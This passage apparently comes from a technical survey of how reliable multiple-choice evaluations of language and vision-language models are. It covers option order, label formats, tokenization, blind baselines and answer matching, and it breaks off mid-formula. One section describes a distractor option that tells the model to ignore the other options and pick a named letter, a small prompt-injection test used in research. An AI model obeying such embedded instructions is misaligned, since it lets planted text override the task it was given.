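OpenFlamingo's 36.7% came almost entirely from luck or a preference for certain answer positions. InternLM-XComposer2 scored below the two commercial models when asked each question once, but above them under the strict rule. If its errors had fallen independently on each rotation, it would have answered only about half of the items correctly in every rotation. It did better than that, so it mostly failed on the same items each time.

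The strict rule also marks items wrong for reasons unrelated to order. GPT-4V declined to answer in 1.8% of cases, mostly when asked to name a celebrity, and a single refusal fails the whole item. Counting every refusal as correct would raise its score on the main test set from 74.3% to 76.2%. The strict rule also fails items when a model's answers vary even though the prompt stays the same, as GPT-6 Luna's did in the tests by Ok and colleagues.

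Liu and colleagues consider the wider gaps between models an advantage of the strict rule. LLaVA-1.5 13B led the 7B version by 2.1 points when each question was asked once and by 4.7 under the strict rule. The extra 2.6 points reflect the larger model's steadier answers, so the wider gap measures consistency as well as image understanding.

### Every possible order

Rotating K options tests only K of the possible orders. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every order, which means 24 orders for four options, 6 for three and 2 for two. They read the label probabilities of 11 language models and 13 vision-language models, all now obsolete, and every model lost accuracy. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 fell from 64.8% in the original order to 40.4% when it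 had to be right in every order, and Llama 2 7B fell from 40.9% to 6.2%. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that combine an image with general knowledge, Emu2-Chat fell from 81.9% to 63.7%.

Zong and colleagues report that more than half of the vision-language results fell "below random chance", but they compare the results with the chance of getting a single answer right. A model that guessed independently for each order would almost never be right in all 24, so even Llama's 6.2% is far above what such guessing would give.

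They also removed distractors to see whether shorter lists would solve the problem. Each cell gives accuracy in the original order, then in every order:

| Model and test | K = 4 | K = 3 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 64.8 → 40.4 | 70.8 → 43.0 | 79.3 → 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 40.9 → 6.2 | 48.8 → 8.7 | 63.3 → 20.3 |
| InstructBLIP 13B, SEED-Bench | 53.7 → 28.8 | 61.2 → 43.0 | 72.8 → 57.2 |
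| InstructBLIP 13B, A-OKVQA | 77.9 → 55.4 | 81.7 → 48.3 | 88.6 → 56.5 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that models remain highly sensitive to option order even with two options. However, the size of the effect in these shortened tests is doubtful. InstructBLIP did worse on A-OKVQA with three options in 6 orders than with four options in 24, although the shortened test should have been easier.

The two-option figures for MMLU are also odd. GPT-3.5 was right on 79.3% of items in the original order and on 50.8% in both orders, so it was right on at most 71.5% in the reversed order. The same calculation gives a drop for all 11 language models, including models that favour opposite positions. Reversing the options should have helped some of them, so the shortened tests probably differed in something besides order.

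BoolQ, which has two options to begin with, gives clearer evidence. Llama 2 7B answered 61.8% of BoolQ questions correctly in the original order, but only 8.2% correctly in both the original and swapped orders. Random guessing would get 25% right in both orders, so the model must often have chosen the same letter after the options swapped places.

Zong and colleagues observe that larger models in the same family are generally more accurate and lose less accuracy. On MMBench questions, LLaVA-1.5 lost 42.2 points with 7 billion parameters and 13.9 with 13 billion. But the two sizes of InstructBLIP lost almost the same amount on A-OKVQA (22.4 and 22.5 points), and Llama 2's loss on MMLU shrank only from 34.7 points to 31.5 between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models also answered more questions correctly, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

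Training helped more. Zong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on ARC Challenge questions. Ordinary training raised the share of questions it answered correctly in every option order from 8.0% to 15.0%, while training on the same questions with shuffled options raised it to 47.7%.

The labels also affected which orders caused errors. When Zong and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with lowercase letters, the pattern of Llama 2 13B's answers across orders stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.76. With Roman numerals the correlation was 0.36, although accuracy in the original order fell by less than 3 points.

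### Forty-eight ways to print the same options

Changing the labels can reorder a ranking even when the scores are averaged over every rotation. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven open multimodal models on five datasets. They created 48 formats with the same meaning by combining four sets of labels (A, a, 1 and I), four ways of marking off the label ("A.", "A:", "A)" and "(A)") and three separators between options (a line break, a comma and a semicolon). They used the averaging rule, so rotation cancelled any advantage from the position of the key.

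Qwen2.5-VL ranked first in all 48 formats on two of the datasets and in 47 on a third, but the models below it changed places. On each of the other two datasets, three different models ranked first in at least one format. The most extreme case was LLaVA-OneVision, on A-OKVQA:

| Format | Accuracy (%) | Valid labels (%) | Accuracy on valid answers (%) | Rank of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A.", line breaks | 91.1 | 100 | 91.1 | 1 |
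| "A.", commas | 89.9 | 100 | 89.9 | 1 |
| "(a)", line breaks | 42.4 | 47.5 | 89.3 | 6 |
| "I.", line breaks | 59.9 | 99.4 | 60.2 | 7 |

Rosenthal and colleagues highlight the difference of almost 50 points between the second and third rows, but their scoring accepts only an exact label. In the "(a)" format, more than half of the model's outputs were not valid labels, and the model was right on 89.3% of the rest. The fall comes mainly from answers that the scoring did not recognize, a problem that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found in text-only tests. Rosenthal and colleagues say that failures to follow the instructions play only a minor role, which is true of most formats but not of the largest falls.

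The Roman numeral results are better evidence of a real format effect because nearly all of the answers were valid. Changing "A." to "I." moved LLaVA-OneVision from first place to last. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the model strongly preferred certain numerals. Averaging over rotations spreads the resulting loss of accuracy evenly over the options but does not remove it.

### When the label disappears into another token

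Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the instability to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for the model. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")". The prompt then never contains "A" as a separate token, although the model is supposed to answer with that token. The model represents "A" and "(A" separately and must have learned that they refer to the same option.

The table compares formats where at least one label loses its own token with formats where every label keeps its own. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the representations of the fused and plain labels, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

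| Model | Tokenizer | Similarity | Change in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Llama | 0.03 | −43.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2 | 0.27 | −30.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | Qwen2 | 0.26 | −18.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | Llama | 0.01 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2 | 0.24 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4 | GPT-2 | 0.61 | +4.2 |

The tokenizer of the seventh model, Gemma-3, kept the plain label in every format, and the model's accuracy varied least, which fits the explanation. But tokenization can't be the whole cause, because three models use the same Qwen2 tokenizer and their accuracy changed by −30.6%, −18.3% and +0.9%. Similarity doesn't predict the losses well either, since Phi-3.5 has the lowest similarity and a small loss.

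The fused token probably lowers scores because some models copy it from the prompt and begin their answer with "(a". Rosenthal and colleagues allowed only as many output tokens as the longest label needs, and their exact comparison would reject "(a". This would explain why so many answers were invalid in precisely these formats. Qwen2-VL shows the same pattern with capital letters. Its accuracy on A-OKVQA fell from 86.6% with "A." to 79.0% with "(A)", but 86.1% of its valid answers were still correct.

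The problem can affect published results, because A-OKVQA's standard format is "(a)" with line breaks, and the widely used test MMMU prints its labels as "(A)". Rosenthal and colleagues chose the best format for each model on one small dataset and used it on the others. This raised the average score on A-OKVQA by about 22 points but changed the averages on the other datasets by less than one point, so most of the benefit came from dropping a format that some models couldn't handle.

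They also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it generates a new one. Across label sets, accuracy was higher when certain parts of the model attended more clearly to one label than to the label with the next most attention. The correlation was 0.93 on both datasets, but it rests on only four or five label sets and doesn't show that clearer attention caused the higher accuracy.

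### Size and open answers

Larger models were not always steadier. Rosenthal and colleagues ran the 48 formats on bigger versions of two of their models and on two commercial models, using V*Bench, a set of about 190 questions about small details in large images:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 77.4 | 72.7 | 81.7 | 9.1 |
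| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.5 | 78.9 | 81.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 34.4 | 32.3 | 36.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 45.1 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.1 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 4.2 |

The larger Qwen model's accuracy varied much less with format than the smaller one's, although the smaller model still scored higher in 7 of the 48 formats. The larger Gemma model varied more than the smaller one, but this is weak evidence that size made it less stable. Rotating the V*Bench questions gives 596 prompts, and blind guessing would get about 32% of them right. The smaller model, Gemma-3 4B, averaged 34.4%, so its accuracy could hardly fall when the format changed. The same applies to its small variation in the tokenizer comparison, at least on this dataset.

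Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and had a language model judge the free answers. Kendall's tau between the multiple-choice and free-answer rankings of the seven models was 0.67 on V*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. The two tests therefore put roughly 17%, 24% and 45% of the model pairs in opposite order. The seven models were of similar size and make only 21 pairs, and the judge came from the same family as some of them. The low agreement shows that the two tests are not interchangeable here, but it does not show which one ranks the models better.

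### Prompt wording and the versions of MMMU-Pro

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) varied the instructions instead of the options. They tried 61 prompts on ten multimodal models and three benchmarks, and accuracy shifted by up to 15%. Random decoding can't explain this for the open models, because repeated runs of the same prompt on one benchmark had a standard deviation below 0.3 points.

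Their simplest prompt tells the model to answer directly with the option letter. They compared it with a trimmed mean, the average over all prompts after removing the best and worst 10%. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two of the benchmarks:

| Model | MMStar, simple prompt | MMStar, trimmed mean | MMMU-Pro, simple prompt | MMMU-Pro, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 1B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 36.6 | 33.1 |
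| InternVL2.5 8B | 62.5 | 61.6 | 49.5 | 47.8 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 68.5 | 67.2 | 59.3 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 57.8 |

On MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5 38B leads GPT-4o by 5.8 points with the simple prompt and by 0.1 points with the trimmed mean. GPT-4o did better with prompts that allowed reasoning, which the simple prompt does not. Among the InternVL models, the smallest model's score fell the most with more elaborate prompts, but the 38B model was no steadier than the 8B model by this measure.

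Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that commercial models are more sensitive to prompts than open ones. But some of their prompts are meant to mislead. One that tells the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes cut the commercial models' accuracy by about half. A model that obeys this prompt is following instructions well, so the drop does not mean that its scores are unreliable under ordinary prompts.

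When Ismithdeen and colleagues tested open models, including LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, printing the labels as "(A)" gave slightly better average results than the simple prompt. They extracted the answer from the model's output instead of requiring an exact match. When they checked two models by hand, the extracted letter agreed with a human reading more than 99% of the time. This supports the view that much of the harm from "(A)" comes from how testers read the answer.

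*MMMU-Pro* (2024) revises MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions with images and four options. Text-only models could answer some MMMU questions, either because the image was irrelevant or because they could infer the answer from the options. The revision removes these questions, raises the number of options from four to ten, and adds a version in which the question appears inside the image. It has 1,730 questions.

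A fall in score from MMMU to MMMU-Pro reflects all of these changes together, just as a fall from MMLU to MMLU-Pro reflects both new options and new questions. Comparing the four-option and ten-option versions of the same questions shows the effect of option count more clearly, though the added distractors can still differ in quality. Putting the question inside the image also tests whether the model can read the text, but a tokenizer can't merge the option labels with a bracket when they are part of the picture.

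### Answering without the image

Filtering out questions that can be answered from the text alone matters because the older benchmarks contain many of them. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. If every MMMU question has four options, the models could answer about 35% of them without the image, after correcting for guessing. According to *MMGist*, some questions can be answered this way because the wording or the options make only one answer plausible, and others because the answer is a fact the model learned in training.

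A blind score, or accuracy without the image, has to be compared with chance. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 49% and 60% without the image and between 57% and 94% with it. A blind score of 54% would be close to chance if every question had two options, but far above chance with four.

Blind scores can also reveal a difference that ordinary scores hide. In *HumanVQA*, GPT-6 Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it, while GPT-4.1 scored 87.0% and 59.6%. The models are only 1.4 points apart with the image, but GPT-4.1 gets more of its score from the text. One way to allow for this is to put the blind score in place of 1/K in the correction for chance:

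visual gain = (accuracy with image − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This gives 75% for GPT-6 Luna and 68% for GPT-4.1. The formula assumes that a model shown the image still gets right every question it got right without the image, which may be untrue if the image leads it to a wrong answer.

Lucky guesses make it hard to identify which questions need no image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) examined a rule that flags a question if at least one of several models answers it correctly without the image. With five models, the rule flagged 61.0% of 2,280 multiple-choice questions. It would have flagged 69.9% if the models had guessed independently at random, so the 61.0% doesn't measure the share of questions that can be answered from text alone. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works, the rule flagged 17.5%.

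Liu and colleagues used a better filter for MMBench. They flagged a question only if more than half of their text-only models answered it correctly, and people then checked the flagged questions. If five models guessed at random on four-option questions, this rule would flag about 10% of the questions, while a rule requiring at least one correct answer would flag 76%. After this filtering, GPT-4 scored 2.9% on MMBench without images. The score was low partly because GPT-4 was one of the filtering models and partly because the strict circular rule applied.

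Repeating a blind test can also expose guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. The tasks call for free-form answers graded against a rubric, but many of the lucky passes came from questions with two possible answers. In one case, the model correctly named the side on which a puck passed a player when it had no video, but got it wrong three times with the video.

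Removing the image may hardly change a score either because the task is too hard or because models can answer it without the image. Telling these cases apart requires the scores themselves as well as the difference between them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports examples of both. Three models scored 0% on one task with and without images. On a five-option question about volume, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images, apparently because the test's fixed layout gave the answer away.

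Test makers can avoid questions that models can answer from the text alone. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which six open models lost 34 to 61 points on the basic questions when the images were removed. It found no sizable group of questions that models could answer from the text alone. A test that requires the images is a more valid measure of visual understanding, because a model can't score well on it from general knowledge or clues in the options.

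MMBench doesn't measure vision alone, even though GPT-4 could hardly answer its questions without the images. In the MMBench experiments, LLaVA-1.5 13B and LLaVA-InternLM2-20B had the same image-processing component and image-and-text training data, but different language models. The version with the stronger language model scored 72.3%, compared with 66.9% for the other.

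## Tests of whether the score reflects knowledge

Removing the picture from an image question shows how much of a model's score comes from the text. In a text-only test, testers can similarly hide the question, hide the options or remove the correct option, and then see how much of the score remains.

### Answering without the question

A model that sees only the four options of the desert item can still rule out the self-contradictory option D. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger drew attention to this problem in 2024 by showing models only the options from three datasets. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer (recounted in Ovcharov, 2026, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*). The researchers found no evidence that memorisation was the cause, and preferences for individual options did not fully explain the result.

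Newer models can also pick correct answers without seeing the questions. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way on items from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

A preference for one answer label can look like an ability to answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. On a subset of 8,128, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the questions, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. However, it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items, so its preference for A could explain the score.

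Placing the correct answer at each label in turn removes the effect of a model's preference for certain labels. If a model ignores the content of the options and picks label *j* with probability q_j, its accuracy is q_j when the correct answer is at *j*. These probabilities add up to 1, so its average accuracy over the K placements is exactly 1/K. Any accuracy above that comes from using the content of the options. On 400 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the correct answer always at A and 65.0% with it always at D, and averaged 35.7% over the four placements. GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is not clearly above the 25% expected by chance.

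Deleting the questions that one fairly weak model could answer from the options alone did not protect a test against stronger models. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of every question, in eight random orders, and deleted the questions it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 questions that were left, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Of 18 models that had no part in the filtering, 14 scored within about 3 points of what they would get from their label preferences alone.

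Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how many clues the options contain by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find the key from the options alone. They tested it on items it had not been trained on:

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Accuracy without the question (%) | Corrected for chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
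| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce this problem. MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, but more of its answers can be guessed from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the cause is the distractors GPT-4-Turbo wrote for it, since a classifier can learn patterns in text from a single source.

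Models under test have usually had no such training, and without it the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models without special training. After correction for chance, most of them gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. The trained classifier shows how much the options reveal, but most models use less of that information.

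### Separating the question's effect from the options'

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, tried to remove the influence of the options from the score itself. Their normalised probability shift compares the probability of an option *x* with and without the question Q, while the list of options C stays the same:

NPSQ(x) = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

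The numerator is how much the question raises the option's log-probability. The denominator is the largest rise possible, which would bring the option's probability to 1. The score is 0 if the question doesn't change the probability and 1 if the question raises the probability to 1. The tester takes the option with the highest score as the model's answer.

The prompt in the cloze format doesn't list the answer options, so the numerator is the PMI score. With the invented figures for the desert item, "arid and parched" has a PMI of 6 out of a possible 14, or 0.43, and "dry and grass covered" has 4 out of 13, or 0.31.

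Cho and colleagues also counted how often the options mattered more than the question. They took the model's two leading options and compared the leader's advantage without the question to the advantage that the question added. If the first was larger, they counted the answer as driven by the options. This applied to roughly 20% to 40% of answers with letters and 50% to 60% with cloze. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU also show how often each kind of answer was right:

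| Format | Answers driven by the options (%) | Of these, right (%) | Of the other answers, right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 52 | 32 | 59 |
| Letters | 24 | 60 | 70 |
| Options listed, texts scored | 24 | 54 | 64 |

In the cloze format, answers driven by the options were right only slightly more often than chance, probably because the model favoured common phrases. When the options were listed, such answers were right more than half the time. This explains why the new score raised accuracy in the cloze format and slightly lowered it in the other two.

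Some absurd distractors affect NPSQ less than the usual scores. When Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong ending in each HellaSwag item with "Hello, everyone.", the Llama model chose it 93% of the time by raw cloze probability and less than 0.2% of the time by NPSQ. In the letter format on MMLU, their distractor was an instruction to ignore the other options, with one letter named as the best answer. This distractor received 27% of answers by the usual readout and 10% by NPSQ.

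However, NPSQ measures how much the question changes the probability a model gives each option, rather than the final probability. Suppose a model gives the key a probability of 95% from the options alone and 90% once it sees the question, while a distractor rises from 2% to 6%. The key scores −1.05 and the distractor 0.28, so NPSQ marks the model wrong even though it gives the right answer a probability of 90%. The measure is useful for finding items where the question hardly matters, but it is a doubtful replacement for accuracy.

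### Answering without the options

Hiding the options tests whether a model can produce the answer itself. Raman and colleagues did this on 15 benchmarks and defined "exploitation" as

E = (M − 1/K) − O × (1 − 1/K)

where M is accuracy with options and O is accuracy without them. This equals M minus O + (1 − O)/K, the score of a model that answers what it can and guesses the rest. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 77.3% without options, so guessing would bring it to 83% on four-option questions, and only accuracy above that counts as exploitation.

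Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when given answer options than without them, far more than guessing can explain. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. They picked the option closest to their own result in about 23% of the cases in which they were right with options and wrong without, so this was not the main reason for their higher scores.

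Raman and colleagues had models reason before seeing the options and then choose a letter with no further reasoning. The models' scores were still a good guide to how well they answered without options. Scores were higher when models could reason about the options, for instance by substituting each one into an equation.

Some of the gap probably comes from strict marking. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a program that penalises unnecessary precision, so if the listed answer is 3.14, an answer of 3.1416 counts as wrong. On a multiple-choice test, a model that calculated 3.1416 would pick 3.14 and be marked correct.

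*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) tested 12 newer models on 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. Correcting the first figure for guessing gives 76.4%, so guessing explains about 6 of the 31 points lost.

They also report that multiple-choice scores make small models look closer to large ones. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 without. Guessing alone can account for the difference between these leads, because correcting for it on four-option questions raises a 10.1-point lead to 13.5.

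Guessing cannot explain the changes in ranking, because it cannot reverse the order of two models that take the same four-option test. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, scored about 1 point above Mistral Large 3 with answer options. Without them, its score fell by 37.6 points, and the published costs per correct answer imply that it finished about 9 points behind Mistral Large 3.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from every question in the three benchmarks, including some questions that make no sense without them. One asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar, so a model could answer with a true statement that doesn't match the answer key. The 31-point fall therefore overstates how much knowledge the models lack, and working out by how much would require checking the questions.

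### Matching free answers to a reference

To deal with this problem, Chandak and colleagues had people remove the unsuitable questions. They then used answer matching, in which the model answers without seeing the options and a second language model checks whether that answer means the same as the key. The second model does not need subject knowledge, because it only compares two answers.

To see which method best identifies correct free answers, they tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

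| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging answers without the key | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |

Judging each option separately gave Qwen an accuracy of about 50%, and answer matching gave it about 52%. But the two methods often differ on which problems the model solved.

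About 85% of the disagreements behind the low figure for ordinary multiple choice were problems that the model got right with options and wrong without them. The marking was sound, because a multiple-choice test records only whether the model chose the right option, and it did. The low figure shows that choosing an answer is a poor substitute for producing one, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics.

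Chandak and colleagues graded by hand 800 free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. They kept 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond, where both graders agreed that the question was specific and had only one right answer. Recent language models' grades agreed with the human grades about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other.

The ranking of 17 models changed when they wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably in the ranking on MMLU-Pro, and so did Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that rose. Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only 60%. All these models are now old, so their scores are little guide to how hard the questions are for current ones. The changes in ranking alone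 do not show which format is better, as was also true of the image models that changed places on open questions, but here human grading supports using the free-answer scores to measure how well models produce answers.

### Taking away the right option

A model may pick "arid and parched" because it knows the answer or because the other three options look worse. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* tests this on questions that each model had answered correctly in every order of the options. The models first judged each option separately as true or false. In another test, "None of the above" replaced the correct option. The table shows the results on MMLU in per cent, without solved examples:

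| Model | Accepts the right option | Rejects a wrong option | Chooses "None of the above" when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3 | 43.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 60.3 |

Llama 3 70B accepted more than half of the wrong options, even though it had never chosen any of them over the right answer. It may have been picking the best option available, but a general tendency to say "yes" could produce the same pattern. The "None of the above" results are better evidence because the model could not get those questions right just by agreeing. GPT-4o still chose an option it had consistently rejected, or gave no usable answer, on about 40% of the questions.

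In a further test, the models were told to mark every correct option on questions they had previously got wrong. GPT-4o marked the keyed answer 89.9% of the time and its earlier wrong choice 90.8% of the time. Nobody had added a second right answer to these questions, so this tests only whether the model treats several options as right. The instruction may also have encouraged it to mark more than one.

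Testing "None of the above" only where it is correct has another weakness, because a model could score 100% by always choosing it. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) therefore uses it both as the key and as a distractor. Raman and colleagues also did this, with "No other option is correct" replacing the key on one question in K and a distractor on the rest. Most of the models they tested scored 2 to 15 points lower with this option present.

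DeepSeek R1 70B, a reasoning model, chose "None of the above" on 58% of the questions where it was right and about 6% of those where it was wrong. The model used the option selectively, but still missed many cases in which every other answer was wrong. Song and colleagues' arithmetic experiment had shown a similar failure in GPT-3.5, whose reasoning was often right even when it did not reject the listed numbers. A low score on questions with "None of the above" can therefore reflect a tendency not to reject all the listed answers, as well as missing knowledge.

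### When using the options is legitimate

Recognising the right option without seeing the question can require knowledge. One of Ovcharov's questions asks what a child under 14 may do without an adult. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". A model that knows the Ukrainian Civil Code can recognise its wording in the correct option.

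Memorisation could also explain the models' success, since the exam had been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one distractor and asking models to reproduce it, a task that knowledge of the law would not help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the hidden text in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Neither model was more likely to find the key without the question on those items than on others, so memorisation probably explains little of their success.

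Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of reasoning from three models that had seen only the options for ARC items. Some used shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer, but this is a plausible account of how a model with real knowledge could succeed without seeing the question.

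Subtracting a model's options-only score from its full score can remove credit for items that the model could also answer from the question. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on Ovcharov's filtered questions when shown only the options, and 95.8% on a sample of 400 with the questions shown as well. Given only the questions, it could probably have answered many of the items it got right from the options. The score is inflated only by items that a model can answer from the options but not from the question. Counting these would require running the same items once with only the options and once with only the question.

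Some questions make no sense without the options, such as the ARC Challenge items that Borchmann identified as requiring a comparison. Such items also make up 21% of ARC Easy. Showing all the options together reduced the gap between ARC Easy and ARC Challenge up to sixfold, so much of the Challenge set's supposed extra difficulty came from how testers presented the questions.

Borchmann found the same on other tests. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 48% to 89% when the prompt listed all the options. On SIQA, a test of social common sense, listing them raised a Llama 70B model's accuracy by 24 points. Researchers had used low SIQA scores as evidence that language models lack social intelligence. Both comparisons are with the cloze format, but the argument applies even more strongly to free answers, where the model has no list of options at all. Chandak and colleagues removed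 more than half of their questions as unsuitable for free answers, and the rest were disproportionately about science and mathematics, so the questions that suit free answers are an unrepresentative sample of the original test.

Grading free answers also introduces errors. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a veterinarian check 50 of their grader's decisions, and the veterinarian agreed with 49. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to have caused a fall of 31 points, but 50 decisions across 12 models are too few to show whether the grader treats two closely ranked models equally.

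In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that multiple choice is worth repairing because comparing answers is a useful skill, for example when one language model judges the work of another. But they estimate that only about 7% of requests to ChatGPT call for evaluating or comparing something, so they want multiple choice to stop being the standard format. They propose short free answers, or multiple-choice questions where the model also explains its choice and testers grade the explanation too.

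For tests that keep the options, they recommend borrowing from educators, who have written rules for good questions and use item response theory to find bad ones. They also suggest deducting points for wrong answers and letting models decline to answer. Like the correction for guessing, this penalty can cancel the benefit of blind guessing, but a model still gains on average if it guesses after ruling out a wrong option.

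Better distractors can remove some clues. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the key without the question by picking the one item that does not belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger changed the engine to a gas stove, the model no longer found the key. That is a single example, and other repairs have gone wrong. Ovcharov replaced distractors with correct answers to other legal questions, and Sonnet's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance means the options still contain a clue, but it now favours the wrong answers.

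### What more options would change

Adding options reliably reduces only the share of the score that comes from blind guessing. Suppose a model recognises the key from the options alone on 30% of items and guesses on the rest. It scores 47.5% with four options and 37% with ten, but it still recognises the key on the same 30%. Extra distractors can reduce that 30% only if they are as convincing as the key. If one language model writes all the distractors, its style may make the key easier to find, as the classifier's results on MMLU-Pro suggest.

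More options can also make elimination harder. A model that picks the least wrong option will fail on questions where it ranks a new distractor above the key. But a longer list doesn't test whether the model can tell if any option is right, as "None of the above" does. It also can't show whether the model could have produced the answer itself, because the answer is still in the list.

Changing the form of the options can be more effective than adding options at preventing models from answering without the question. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, the four-option items list several statements in the question and offer choices such as "i and iii". These choices mean nothing without the question, so GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when they saw only the choices, slightly below the 25% expected by chance.

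Adding options can change the right answer when a question depends on comparing them, as in Borchmann's example of the heaviest animal.

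## How to compare two models on a multiple-choice test

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 72% on the same 1,000 four-option items. Another 1,000 items of the same kind might have put A ahead. To judge how likely that is, a tester needs to know how often the models differ on individual items, which the two scores don't show:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 50 |
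| A wrong | 70 | 230 |

### Pairing the items

If the models had taken separate sets of items, the variance of the gap between their scores would be the sum of the two scores' variances. The standard error of the gap would be √(0.70 × 0.30/1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28/1,000), or 2.0 points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, would run from −2.0 to 6.0 points.

But A and B took the same items, and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends working with the difference on each item, which is 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. If b is the share of items that only B gets right and a the share that only A gets right, the paired standard error is

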